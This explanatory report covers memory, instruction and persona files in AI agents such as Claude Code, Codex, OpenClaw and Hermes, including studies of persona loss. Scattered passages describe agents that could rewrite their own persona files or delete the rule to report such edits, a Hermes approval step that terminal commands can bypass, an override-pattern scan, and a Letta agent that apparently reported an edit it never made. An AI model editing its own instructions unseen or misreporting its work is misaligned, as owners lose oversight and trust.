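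1. Claude decides whether the correction would be useful in a future conversation. It skips anything it could work out from the code and anything already in CLAUDE.md.
2. It writes the correction to a file of its own, perhaps `feedback_testing.md`, and adds a line to an index called MEMORY.md. Claude Code can record the time in the note, and the owner sees a message that Claude has saved a memory.
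3. When the next session starts, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever is smaller. The note itself stays on disk.
4. If the line in the index looks relevant, Claude opens the note.

The correction can get lost if Claude judges it not worth saving, or if Claude saves it but doesn't open the note later. In the second case, the correction would be stored but not active, in Perrier and Bennett's terms, unless the line in the index already states the rule.

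The notes also stay in a folder on one machine, tied to one project, so a colleague's Claude Code doesn't receive them. Subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts for part of a task, usually don't receive them either. If Claude gave a subagent the job of publishing the website, the subagent would normally start without the owner's correction. The owner could avoid both problems by asking Claude to add the rule to CLAUDE.md. If she only asks Claude to remember the rule, Claude saves it in auto memory.

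The `/memory` command lists the instruction files and opens the folder of notes, which are plain text that the user can edit or delete. The user can also turn off auto memory with this command, and according to Anthropic's *settings reference*, Claude then neither reads nor writes notes. The reference adds that a user can turn off auto memory for a single project.

A bad note is easy to delete, but finding out where it came from is harder. Letta keeps a version history with Git, but Anthropic describes none for these notes. Claude Code also deletes old conversation records after a set period, while the notes stay until the user or Claude removes them. Someone who finds a strange rule months later may know when Claude last wrote it but have no way to check what the user said.

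### Tidying the notes

Claude Code checks the index each time Claude writes to it. When the index is near its limit, Claude Code prompts Claude to shorten entries, merge them or drop stale ones. When the index is over the limit, Claude Code still saves the text but returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the index, because the next session would not load the part past the limit.

In March 2026, Sawers reported that Anthropic was developing "auto dream" for Claude Code, a feature that would periodically review and rewrite the saved notes to remove stale details and contradictions. In late November, Anthropic's settings reference listed no such feature beside its settings for auto memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a similar feature for that product, called "dreaming", as a research preview. It runs on a schedule, looks for patterns in past sessions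 and stored memories, and curates the memories. Such features may carry some risk, since GPT-5.4 got worse at puzzles it could already solve when Zhang, Lin and colleagues had it keep updating its lessons.

### Context that the model may disregard

Both stores are only text in the context window, so the software does not stop Claude from breaking a rule written there. For a rule that must hold, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point, such as before every commit. A hook can block an action regardless of the model's output.

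A company's administrators can install an organisation-wide CLAUDE.md that individual developers cannot exclude from their sessions, but Claude may still fail to follow it. Anthropic therefore tells companies to use that file for guidance, such as coding style, and to ban particular commands or files in the settings, which the software enforces.

Anyone who can commit to a repository can change the project memory files that every colleague's agent reads. As a partial safeguard, Claude Code asks the user for approval before a project's CLAUDE.md file can import a file from outside the project.

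### The human file can start as a model's draft

The division between a human store and a model store is loose, because Claude can help write the human one. If a user runs the command `/init`, Claude examines the code and writes a CLAUDE.md with the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. If the file already exists, Claude suggests improvements instead. An optional version of the command asks the user questions and shows a proposal before it writes anything.

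Anthropic suggests that users then add to CLAUDE.md what Claude could not have discovered by itself. A good time to do this is when Claude repeats a mistake, or when the user types the same correction as in the last session. Without these additions, the file only repeats what Claude can read in the code. Claude can also review the file later through the `/doctor` command, which proposes removing directory layouts, dependency lists and architecture overviews while keeping pitfalls and the reasons behind rules.

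### AGENTS.md and the memory of Codex

AGENTS.md is a common name for a file with the same kind of instructions, meant to work across coding agents. Claude Code did not read it directly in September 2026, but now does if there is no CLAUDE.md in the current folder or any folder above it. A private CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so a programmer who adds one for personal notes stops Claude Code from reading the team's AGENTS.md unless they change a setting.

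OpenAI's Codex first reads an AGENTS.md file in the user's home folder, then reads those from the top of the project down to the current folder and joins them all. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that files closer to the current folder override earlier ones because they appear later in the prompt. Anthropic uses the same arrangement but describes it less confidently, and in both cases the result depends on how the model resolves a conflict. Codex has one override that doesn't depend on the model. If a folder contains a file called AGENTS.override.md, the software loads it and ignores the folder's ordinary AGENTS.md. By default, Codex stops adding files when their total size reaches 32 KiB. Because it starts at the top of the project, the instructions closest to the current folder are the first to be left out.

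Codex also has a store that models write, described in OpenAI's *Memories*. As of May 2026 it differed from Claude Code's in several ways:

| | Auto memory in Claude Code | Memories in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On | Off |
| Time of writing | During the session | In the background, once a conversation has been idle for a while |
| Writer | The model doing the work | A model that extracts notes from each conversation and a model that consolidates them, which users can choose separately |
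| Contents | An index and one file per note | Summaries, lasting entries, recent inputs and supporting evidence from earlier conversations |
| Editing by hand | Supported at any time | Possible, but OpenAI advises against relying on it |

The supporting evidence should make a Codex note easier to check than one of Claude's, but the user may not be present when Codex writes it. Users can exclude a single conversation from memory. They can also exclude all conversations that used web search or other outside sources, which would keep text from a web page out of the agent's lasting notes. OpenAI tells teams to put any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md and to treat the memories as a convenience.

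### What people put in the files

Very little of the text in these files describes the agent itself. For *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot from 1,925 public code repositories. They sorted a sample of 332 files by hand into 16 overlapping categories. Testing was the most common topic, appearing in 75.9% of the sample, followed by how to write the code (70.8%) and the system's architecture (68.1%). Security appeared in 14.8% and performance in 14.5%.

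The category closest to identity, which covers the agent's role and behaviour, appeared in 24.1% of files. This figure overstates the amount of persona text, because the category also includes instructions for connecting other AI tools. One file, for a community website, describes the agent as an expert in React and Next.js, two tools for building web pages. This line has the form of a persona, but it covers only competence at the job and includes no name, history or values.

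The design of these files leaves little room for self-description. Several different agents may read the same AGENTS.md, so a name or character in it would apply to all of them. Auto memory has a category for the user but none for the agent's character. Its feedback notes come closest to self-description because they record how someone wanted Claude to behave differently, but a note such as "run all the tests" would apply to any agent on the project. The personal agent OpenClaw also keeps its working rules in an AGENTS.md, but its persona is in a separate file.

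The instruction files keep growing. Depending on the agent, between 59% and 67% of them changed in more than one commit, and the typical gap between changes was one to three days. In a sample of 100 later commits, 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones and 19 deleted some. These counts do not separate people's edits from agents' edits, and some projects ask agents to edit the files. One file includes a request that AI agents update it whenever they learn something that future tasks might need.

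Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also looked at two projects that had added a rule to their instruction files to indent code by four spaces. In a project that used Claude Code, 60.8% of the agent's new lines broke the rule before it was added and 11.0% afterwards. In one that used Copilot, the share fell from 20.2% to 7.6%. Other things may have changed too, and the 60.8% figure is based on only 342 lines, but one would expect an instruction file to work best with a simple rule that software can check.

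### Whether the files help agents finish tasks

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026). Older benchmarks lacked tasks from projects whose developers had written such files, so the team built a set of 138 bug fixes and feature requests from 12 little-known Python projects that had them. They also used SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects without such files.

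Each agent attempted each task once without an instruction file and once with a file that a model had written using the agent's recommended command, such as `/init`. On the new tasks, each agent also made an attempt with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if its code passed both the project's tests and new tests written for the task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, model's file | New tasks, no file | New tasks, model's file | New tasks, developers' file |
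|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

On average, success was about half a point lower with the model-written files on SWE-bench Lite and two points lower on the new tasks. If the files had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance 87% and 37% of the time, respectively. Success was 2.4 points higher with the developers' files, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance 21% of the time. None of these results is good evidence that the files help or hurt.

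The developers' files beat the model-written ones by about four points (p = 0.038). That passes the usual 5% threshold, but it is one of four comparisons, and correcting for multiple tests would raise the p-value above 5%. The standard error for a single agent on the new tasks is about four points, so the study could easily miss a real gain of two or three points, and its results don't show that the files are useless.

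The effect on cost is much clearer. On average across the four agents, model-written files raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. GPT-5.2's cost rose the most, from $0.38 per task without a file to $0.57 with a model-written one.

### Why obedience can cost more and gain nothing

Judging by the logs of these runs, the agents generally followed the files, although Voria and colleagues found that agents ignored some instructions. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. Part of this gap must come from differences between projects, since there is no reason to mention `uv` in the file of a project that doesn't use it. But agents with an instruction file also ran more tests, searched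 more and read more files than on the same tasks without one. GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens when it had a model-written file.

All of this adds to the cost, and it leads to a solution only if the agent would have failed without the added step or fact. Suppose the bookshop's file says to run the complete test suite after every edit. If the agent already knows how to fix the checkout page, it runs the suite five times and submits the same fix it would have submitted anyway. If it has misunderstood the problem, it may still submit a wrong fix after all five runs.

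Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting the testing section from the model-written files and running GPT-5.2 again. The cost per task fell from $0.47 to $0.37 on the new tasks and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench Lite. The success rate rose on one set and fell on the other, by one to three points, and neither change was significant.

Much of the other content was redundant. Nearly all the files that Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen wrote contained an overview of the code, although Claude Code's instructions for drafting the file warn against listing what an agent can easily discover. The overviews did not help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context window.

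When Gloaguen and colleagues removed all other documentation from the projects, the model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. So a model can write a useful summary, but it adds little for an agent that can read the originals. The result may explain why some programmers report large improvements, since many small projects have hardly any documentation. It also supports the cuts that `/doctor` now proposes.

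Gloaguen and colleagues advise against model-written files for now, although the makers of coding agents recommend them. They would limit human-written files to requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere, such as an unusual convention. Using a stronger model to write the files didn't reliably help. When GPT-5.2 or Sonnet 4.5 wrote them for the two weaker agents, success rose by 2% on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 3% on the new tasks. The length of the file made no clear difference either, though the longest file written by developers had only about 2,000 words.

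### What remains untested

The benchmark scores code on whether it passes tests. A team may also want its agent to follow a naming convention, avoid an insecure shortcut or warn a colleague before changing a password, but doing these things would not raise the agent's score. For such a team, a one-fifth increase in cost could be worthwhile. The study also covers only Python, which models handle well, and only models from 2025.

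Nobody corrected the agent in these experiments, which is the larger gap for the question of how agents describe themselves. Each attempt started from scratch with a file based on the state of the code. The developers' files may contain lines that someone added after an agent's mistake, but the study does not separate them from the rest. Claude Code's feedback notes and Codex's memories consist largely of information an agent could not have found in the code, so the finding about redundant overviews does not apply to them.

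Testing such notes would require sessions in which a user corrects the agent, followed by tasks where it could repeat the mistake. It would also require counting the cases where an old correction misleads the agent on a task to which the correction doesn't apply. ACE's gains on AppWorld are encouraging, but its lessons came from seeing whether code ran or failed, whereas a coding agent has to infer from a user's remark how widely the correction applies.

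## OpenClaw and Hermes and the editing of SOUL.md

Coding agents' instruction files contain little about the agent itself. Personal agents, which manage one person's messages, calendar and errands, keep a separate file describing themselves. Two well-known ones, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, call this file SOUL.md. OpenClaw's developers encourage the agent to rewrite it over time, while Nous Research, which makes Hermes, assigns the editing to the user.

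OpenClaw is open-source software that became widely used in early 2026. It connects a tool-using language model to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, runs several of these agents, and its page *OpenClaw AI Agents* stresses that they keep running when nobody is talking to them. About every 30 minutes, a "heartbeat" wakes the agent to check email or do maintenance. An OpenClaw agent therefore has many chances to edit its own description with no user present.

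### The files in OpenClaw's workspace

An OpenClaw agent keeps its files as plain text in one folder. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the standard ones, including these:

| File | Contents | When the agent reads or writes it |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Read every session |
| IDENTITY.md | Name, a line on its character, emoji | Written in the first conversation |
| USER.md | Who the user is and how to address them | Read every session |
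| AGENTS.md | Working rules, including how to use the memory files | Read every session |
| Daily notes | One file per day of what happened | Today's and yesterday's read at the start of a session |
| MEMORY.md | Selected long-term notes | Read only in private sessions with the user |

Keeping MEMORY.md out of group chats protects the user's privacy, but it also keeps out any corrections saved there. If the bookshop owner tells her agent not to joke with customers and it saves this only in MEMORY.md, the agent will still have its joking persona in a group chat with customers, but not the rule against joking.

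OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends editing SOUL.md first if an agent sounds bland, because the harness puts that file into the system prompt. The guide reserves SOUL.md for voice, opinions and style, and AGENTS.md for operating rules. It advises against filling SOUL.md with a life story or a log of changes.

### The first conversation

A new workspace also contains BOOTSTRAP.md, a file with a script for the agent's first conversation. In an earlier version of OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template*, the suggested opening was "Hey. I just came online. Who am I? Who are you?" The agent and the user then chose the agent's name, kind of creature, manner and emoji. The agent could offer suggestions if the user was stuck.

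The November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template* is stricter:

1. If the user's first message asks for real work, the agent does the work before anything else.
2. The agent asks what the user would like to call it. The script forbids it to choose or even suggest a name.
3. The agent proposes one line about its character and picks an emoji. The user can veto or adjust the line once.
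4. If the agent can generate images, it makes four portraits, and the user picks one or skips this step.
5. The agent writes the name, the line and the emoji to IDENTITY.md, and copies the line into SOUL.md. It also runs a command that saves the same identity in OpenClaw's settings, so that chat apps show the right name.
6. The agent offers to install some recommended add-ons and then deletes BOOTSTRAP.md.

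The script calls for a character line "that feels true to you". The agent has no history yet, so the line can only come from the model's training, the template files and what the user has just said. Once saved, the line is in the prompt of every later session, much like the preference for vanilla ice cream that Letta's example agent saved to its persona.

The conversation may also never happen. According to OpenClaw's *Agent bootstrapping*, the software treats a workspace as configured once SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md or USER.md differs from its template, or once a folder of daily notes exists. It then removes BOOTSTRAP.md, the script for the conversation. If the owner first asks the agent to sort her invoices, and the agent saves a note about the work, that note creates the folder. OpenClaw may then delete the script before the agent has asked for a name, leaving the agent with the stock persona.

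### An agent that may rewrite its own file

Every new OpenClaw agent starts with the same SOUL.md. The *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Short instructions follow: help without flattery, have opinions, try to find the answer before asking, and treat access to the user's life as a guest would. A section on boundaries prohibits leaking private information into shared spaces. The last line reads "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it."

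Just above that line, the template includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change, because "it's your soul, and they should know". This is only an instruction, and *Agent workspace* lists no restriction on who may edit these files. Bau Lab writes that the agent can read, edit and extend any of them. The instruction is in a file the agent may rewrite, so an agent could delete it in the same edit it was supposed to report.

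Even a well-behaved agent can fail to tell its owner that it has edited SOUL.md. If it edits the file during a heartbeat at night, it has to send a message or remember to mention the change in the morning. Its report may also be false. Letta's forum agent Ezra, for example, announced a persona update that it may never have made. An owner therefore has to open SOUL.md to know what it contains.

Users can also have an agent rewrite its own SOUL.md by pasting a prompt from the personality guide into a chat. The prompt lists eight changes, which include committing to strong opinions, keeping answers short and allowing swearing when it fits. It also has the agent delete every rule that sounds corporate, meaning any that could appear in an employee handbook. The template's ban on leaking private information fits that description, so an agent that followed the prompt literally would delete it. The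 ban would survive in AGENTS.md, where the guide's division of files would place it, but the template puts it in SOUL.md.

Users can undo a bad edit with Git, the version-control program that Letta also uses. If Git is installed, OpenClaw creates a repository for each new workspace. Its instructions have the user commit, or record, each version by hand, whereas Letta's agents commit their own edits. If an OpenClaw agent rewrites SOUL.md three times between commits, the history keeps only the last version. OpenClaw stores conversation transcripts outside the workspace, so restoring a backup brings back the persona without the conversations that led to it.

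### Hermes and the user's SOUL.md

A table in Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* lists who writes each file. The entry for SOUL.md is "You". The agent writes MEMORY.md, which holds its notes about the machine, the projects and the lessons it has learned, and USER.md, a profile of the user. People write AGENTS.md, which belongs to a code project, as it does in Codex.

Hermes creates a starter SOUL.md if none exists and never overwrites an existing one. Nous Research's *Personality & SOUL.md* explains that the file's text goes first in the system prompt, without a wrapper. If the file is empty, Hermes uses a built-in identity. Helper agents that Hermes starts for part of a task also get the built-in identity, so they don't take on the user's persona.

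A user can temporarily change the agent's manner without editing SOUL.md. The `/personality` command adds one of 14 ready-made characters, such as a teacher or a pirate, on top of the file, and `/personality none` removes it. This is the easiest change to undo in any of these designs, because SOUL.md itself stays the same.

The agent's own two files are small. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* gives limits of 2,200 characters for MEMORY.md, enough for perhaps 8 to 15 notes, and 1,375 for USER.md, enough for perhaps 5 to 10. If a new note doesn't fit, the software returns an error, and the agent has to shorten or remove something before trying again. The agent can add a note, remove one or change a phrase within one. Nous Research withdrew a fourth action, which replaced a whole note, because models used it to change a single phrase and erased the note's other facts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues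 saw similar damage on a larger scale when GPT-5.4 rewrote its lessons in place.

Hermes reads all three files when a session starts and then keeps that snapshot. If the agent saves a note during the session, the software writes it to disk at once but does not add it to the current system prompt. Nous Research designed it this way to reduce cost, since a model provider can reuse its earlier processing of a prompt as long as the beginning stays the same. The snapshot also means that a Hermes agent normally finishes a session under the persona it started with, whereas an edit to a Letta persona applies from the next call.

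On chat apps, however, a session can last for weeks, because Hermes treats a chat as one session until the user types `/new`. According to Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly*, compaction also rebuilds the prompt. Until the user starts a new session or compaction occurs, the system prompt doesn't include a new note, though the agent can still see the exchange that led to it if that exchange is in its context window.

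By default, the agent saves notes without asking. After some turns, a background review rereads the conversation and may add notes or update skills by itself, in which case a short line appears in the chat. If the user switches on approval, the user must approve or reject every save. Even with approval off, if the background review tries to change or remove an existing note, the software holds the edit until the user approves it.

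### Whether the software blocks the edit

Hermes's table goes somewhat further than the instruction in OpenClaw's template, which only divides labour. Nous Research's *Security* states that the agent's file tools can write to SOUL.md only with the user's approval. The background review has only read access to files by default, so it can't propose a new persona while the user is away.

But the same page warns that Hermes's write guards do not cover the terminal, where the agent's commands run under the same account as Hermes. Hermes checks commands for dangerous patterns and asks for approval when it finds one. The published list of patterns includes writing to the file that holds Hermes's passwords, but not writing to SOUL.md. In a session on the user's own machine, a script that the agent runs in response to a typed request can also change files without asking for approval. An agent that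 habitually edits files from the command line could therefore get around the approval step without bad intentions. Nous Research describes the write guards as a way to reduce accidents, not as a barrier to a hostile agent.

Letta's server is stricter because it rejects forbidden changes to a read-only file however the agent makes them. A Hermes user could get similar protection by changing the permissions on SOUL.md in the operating system, as long as the agent's account cannot change them back.

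Hermes also scans SOUL.md and a project's AGENTS.md for patterns typical of an attack, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. If it finds one in AGENTS.md, it blocks the file. If it finds one in SOUL.md, it logs a warning but still loads the text, on the assumption that the user wrote or approved it. Hermes would treat text that the agent added through the terminal the same way. A line such as "I publish small fixes without waiting for the tests" matches none of the patterns, so Hermes would not log a warning.

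The agent can change its manner through notes in memory, without editing SOUL.md. One of Nous Research's sample notes records that the user prefers concise responses, and it goes into the same system prompt as SOUL.md. A model that reads the note will probably write shorter answers, as it would if SOUL.md contained "be concise". Nous Research points out that notes in memory do not alter the persona, which is true of the SOUL.md file. Reserving that file lets the user control how the identity is worded, but not everything in the prompt that shapes how the agent acts.

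Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* describes a command that imports SOUL.md into Hermes unchanged. If the file still has its original ending, the Hermes agent reads that the file is its own to evolve, but its file tools ask the user for permission before editing it. The import only archives IDENTITY.md, where OpenClaw's script stores the agent's name. Unless the user copies the name into SOUL.md, as the guide suggests, the agent keeps its old character but has no record of its name in that file.

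### Dreaming

OpenClaw's agents also have a background process, which its developers call dreaming, that revises their long-term notes. The November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a run at 3 a.m. every day with three phases, none of which writes to SOUL.md. In the light phase, the software gathers recent notes and conversations, removes duplicates and sets aside candidates for the long-term notes. In the REM phase, it summarises recurring themes. In the deep phase, it scores the candidates and moves the best ones into MEMORY.md.

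The score is a weighted sum of six signals. Suppose the bookshop agent's daily notes contain the line "The owner wants to hear which tests I ran before I publish." The values below are invented.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the note matched the searches that found it | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| Frequency | How many short-term signals the note has collected | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.120 |
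| Query diversity | How many different searches found it | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| Recency | How fresh it is | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Consolidation | How strongly it recurs over several days | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Conceptual richness | How many concept tags it has for its length | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.018 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.633 |

If the note also came up in the light or REM phase, it gets a small boost. It must then pass three gates: a minimum score, a minimum number of recalls and a minimum number of different searches. If the gates are set at 0.60, three and three, a note with five recalls from only two different searches stays out of MEMORY.md despite its score.

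None of the six signals measures how important a note is. Suppose the owner said once, yesterday, "Never issue a refund without asking me." With a relevance of 0.90, full recency, a richness of 0.30, 0.10 each for frequency and query diversity, and 0 for consolidation, the note scores 0.477, and OpenClaw does not promote it. In Generative Agents, a high importance rating could have raised such a record's score. OpenClaw assigns a note an importance value from 1 to 10 only when it promotes the note. The owner would do better to have the agent write such a rule directly into AGENTS.md.

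The notes that pass the gates go through several further checks:

- The software drops any candidate whose recorded origin is untrusted or is the system itself, however high its score. This is partly a defence against text planted by outsiders.
- A model without tools compares the remaining candidates with the current MEMORY.md and decides which to add, which to merge and which should supersede an older entry. It returns only these decisions. Ordinary software then builds the new text from the notes themselves and adds a pointer to the source of each.
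- The software rejects the result if it removes more than 25% of the earlier entries, lacks a source pointer, is too long or has the wrong format. It then falls back on adding the new entries at the end.
- Before any accepted rewrite, the software saves the earlier MEMORY.md in a database. It also writes the number of added, merged and superseded entries to a file called DREAMS.md, with short excerpts of the changes.

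This design avoids several failures seen in other systems. The model never writes the text, and the 25% limit would stop a sudden collapse like the one in Dynamic Cheatsheet. The source pointers let a person check a promoted note against the daily file, which Letta's memory entries do not necessarily allow. Before the software reads a conversation, it removes any recalled notes, so an old note can't count as new evidence for itself.

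But the 25% limit applies to each nightly run. In the worst case, a file with 40 entries could lose 10 on the first night, 7 on the second and 5 on the third, and have only 7 of the original entries left after a week without breaking the limit. OpenClaw's documentation includes commands to roll back candidates drawn from old conversations, but none that restores a saved MEMORY.md, so a user who notices the loss may have to recover the earlier text from the database or a Git backup. The documentation also reports no test of whether agents do better with dreaming.

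In mid-2026, OpenClaw's *Dreaming* feature was off by default and could only add entries to MEMORY.md. By November it was on by default and could also merge and replace entries, so an agent's long-term notes now change overnight unless the user turns the feature off. The earlier version removed sensitive content from conversations before reading them, but the later one does not mask secrets, so a password mentioned in a chat could become a candidate for long-term memory.

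Dreaming does not edit SOUL.md, but it can still change how an agent describes itself. A daily note may contain the sentence "I work best when I check with the owner first", and the scoring does not distinguish it from a fact about invoices. Once this self-description is in MEMORY.md, the agent reads it in every private session. Nothing in SOUL.md covers it, including the rule about telling the user.

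### Who should edit the persona

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, explained in a note attached to the project's *BOOTSTRAP.md* (2025) that the new text for IDENTITY.md was meant to invite creativity and present identity as something to discover, and that new agents should start "with spark, not corporate drone energy". An agent that discovers its character needs somewhere to write down what it finds. A user may also not know in advance what sort of assistant would suit them, and it's easier to react to an agent than to write a description of its character.

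Bau Lab makes the broader case for agents that adapt. It describes a new agent as generic, but after a week the agent has an email account, a browser, opinions about AI identity and a feud with another agent over which of them coordinates better. The group's agents set up their own email system, repaired a broken browser after a restart and recorded how they had done it. This self-maintenance is impressive, but almost all of it concerns tools and procedures. A Hermes agent can save the same lessons as notes or skills without being allowed to edit its persona. Only the opinions and the feud come close to a change of character, and Bau Lab presents them more as colourful detail than as a benefit to the user.

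Nous Research's *Use SOUL.md with Hermes* recommends the file to anyone who wants Hermes "to feel like the same assistant every time". *Personality & SOUL.md* explains that Hermes loads the file from one fixed place because this "keeps personality predictable". That argument is about a persona that could change with the folder the user starts from, but it applies at least as well to a persona that the agent edits. Users can see which folder they are in, but they can't see an edit made at night unless the agent mentions it or they open the file.

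Nous Research also warns users not to let two agents share one memory, because the entries would compound into "state neither of them (nor you) authored". A single agent that edits its persona over months runs a similar risk, since many small edits can add up to a character that the user never asked for and that the agent didn't choose in any one session.

An approval step takes the user a few seconds per edit, and persona edits should be rare, whereas an unnoticed bad edit affects every session until someone finds it. This favours Hermes's arrangement for agents that handle money, customers or private messages. Free editing is easier to justify when the user wants a companion or an experiment and would enjoy being surprised, and when each change is committed to version control.

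A Hermes user can ask the agent to draft a new SOUL.md and then approve the change. The agent thus helps shape its own character, but a person still decides whether the draft is used in the next session. OpenClaw has also moved slightly toward user control. Its agents could once suggest their own names and now have to wait for the user to choose one, though they can still rewrite the rest of their persona.

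## Whether the model speaks as the agent its files describe

A persona file affects an agent only while the harness keeps giving its text to the model, but the effect on the agent's manner can then be large. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Five of them differed only in their SOUL.md. The agent whose file told it to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, the one written as an explainer averaged 261, and the one with OpenClaw's default file averaged 92. Each persona had only one agent, and the scheduled prompt reminded the agents to follow SOUL.md, which must have strengthened the effect. Length is also an easy trait for a file to control, and keeping an agent speaking as the same character when its sessions stop and resume is harder.

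### The agent that spoke of Paul as someone else

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped speaking as Paul after a series of scheduled heartbeats. When its user sent an ordinary greeting through Discord, the agent referred to Paul in the third person and claimed that it could not message the user there. The user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent went back to normal conversation.

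In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) reconstructed the incident from a backup. The first explanation was that repeated heartbeats had gradually displaced the persona. To test this, Fraile Navarro rebuilt the conversation with the same model, kept the persona in the system prompt throughout, and in some runs replayed the original messages word for word. The model did not fail in any of the 46 replays.

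The cause was in OpenClaw's source code, so a user who opened SOUL.md would have found nothing wrong with it. The software added the persona to the system prompt when a session began, but not when it resumed. Every heartbeat and later user message resumed the session. From the second turn on, the model therefore received the whole conversation but only the underlying harness's standard system prompt. In one test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first turn and the second, while all 21 earlier messages stayed in place.

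In the main experiment, Fraile Navarro ran 40 sessions that dropped the persona after the first turn and 20 that sent it on every turn. Each session went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user's original greeting. A reply counted as a failure if the agent sent the user its routine heartbeat acknowledgement, didn't recognise that it was talking to the user on Discord, or treated Paul as someone else. The agent failed in 37 of the 40 sessions that dropped the persona and in none of the 20 that kept it.

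| Heartbeats before the greeting | Any failure, persona dropped | Treated Paul as someone else | Sent only the routine acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

One heartbeat was enough to cause the failure, and more heartbeats did not make it more likely. They only changed its form, from a bare acknowledgement to a fluent explanation that the message was meant for Paul. Users would have found the bare acknowledgements hardest to diagnose, because OpenClaw's delivery software at the time discarded replies that contained only an acknowledgement. In 9 of the 37 failed sessions, the user would have received no answer.

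Restoring the persona just before the greeting prevented the failure in all 10 sessions. In five more sessions, Fraile Navarro removed the persona and then restored it within the same conversation, and all five agents went back to speaking as Paul.

The agent could also keep its persona for a while after the persona text dropped out of the prompt. When the first turn was a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul, none of 20 agents later treated Paul as someone else. Unlike a heartbeat, that conversation involved a person and contained much more about Paul, and the experiment doesn't show which difference helped the agent keep its persona.

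### Represented and enacted identity

Fraile Navarro calls an identity represented if the model has information about it in the context window, and enacted if the model speaks as that identity when it writes "I". After the persona was no longer in the system prompt, Paul was still represented in the conversation, but most of the agents enacted a different identity.

An agent can behave normally without speaking as its persona. The user's correction about Discord seemed to solve the problem in February, but in the experiment it restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. One agent dismissed the correction as "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul". Fraile Navarro then asked recovered agents from this experiment and a larger repeat, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that had kept the persona in their prompt did.

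In another test, the user's greeting left out Paul's name. All ten agents without the persona replied with no sign of confusion, then identified themselves as Claude when asked. The switch therefore happened even without the name, which had only revealed it in the original greeting.

The counts of 1 and 17 come from a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro devised after seeing the replies. The planned scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, but the models that coded the replies disagreed about answers that mentioned both Paul and Claude. Depending on the coder, between 6 and 17 of the 17 agents that kept the persona counted as Paul. The revised scheme classifies each reply by the name the agent uses for itself in the first person. An agent that called itself Paul, with Opus 4.5 "under the hood", counts as Paul, but one that called itself Claude and described "Paul" as the bot's name does not. All three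 coding models agreed on every reply under this scheme. Results from a scheme written after the fact are weaker evidence, but the two groups were also far apart under the planned scheme.

These experiments tested one model in one harness, with heartbeats much closer together than in real use. Fraile Navarro thinks the agents called themselves Claude because they fell back on the identity that training gives the model. But the experiments ran in Claude Code, so the prompt that remained also belonged to a Claude product, which could also explain the name.

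The study measured what the agents said about themselves, not whether they still followed Paul's rules. But the missing block also held the heartbeat instructions and information about the chat channel, so the agents had lost more than a name. If the bookshop owner had put "never discuss one customer's order with another" in SOUL.md, her agent could have kept chatting pleasantly with customers after that line was gone from its prompt.

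Users independently reported the same fault in OpenClaw three months later. Its developers now send the persona on every turn by default, though the old behaviour remains available as a legacy mode.

### The assistant's manner in long coding sessions

A coding agent's persona is mostly a manner it gets from training, and it can change even when the system prompt doesn't. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CONTEXTECHO*, using 57 long sessions donated by Claude Code and Codex users. They copied a conversation at some point, asked the model one unrelated question in the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy, so the original session continued unaffected.

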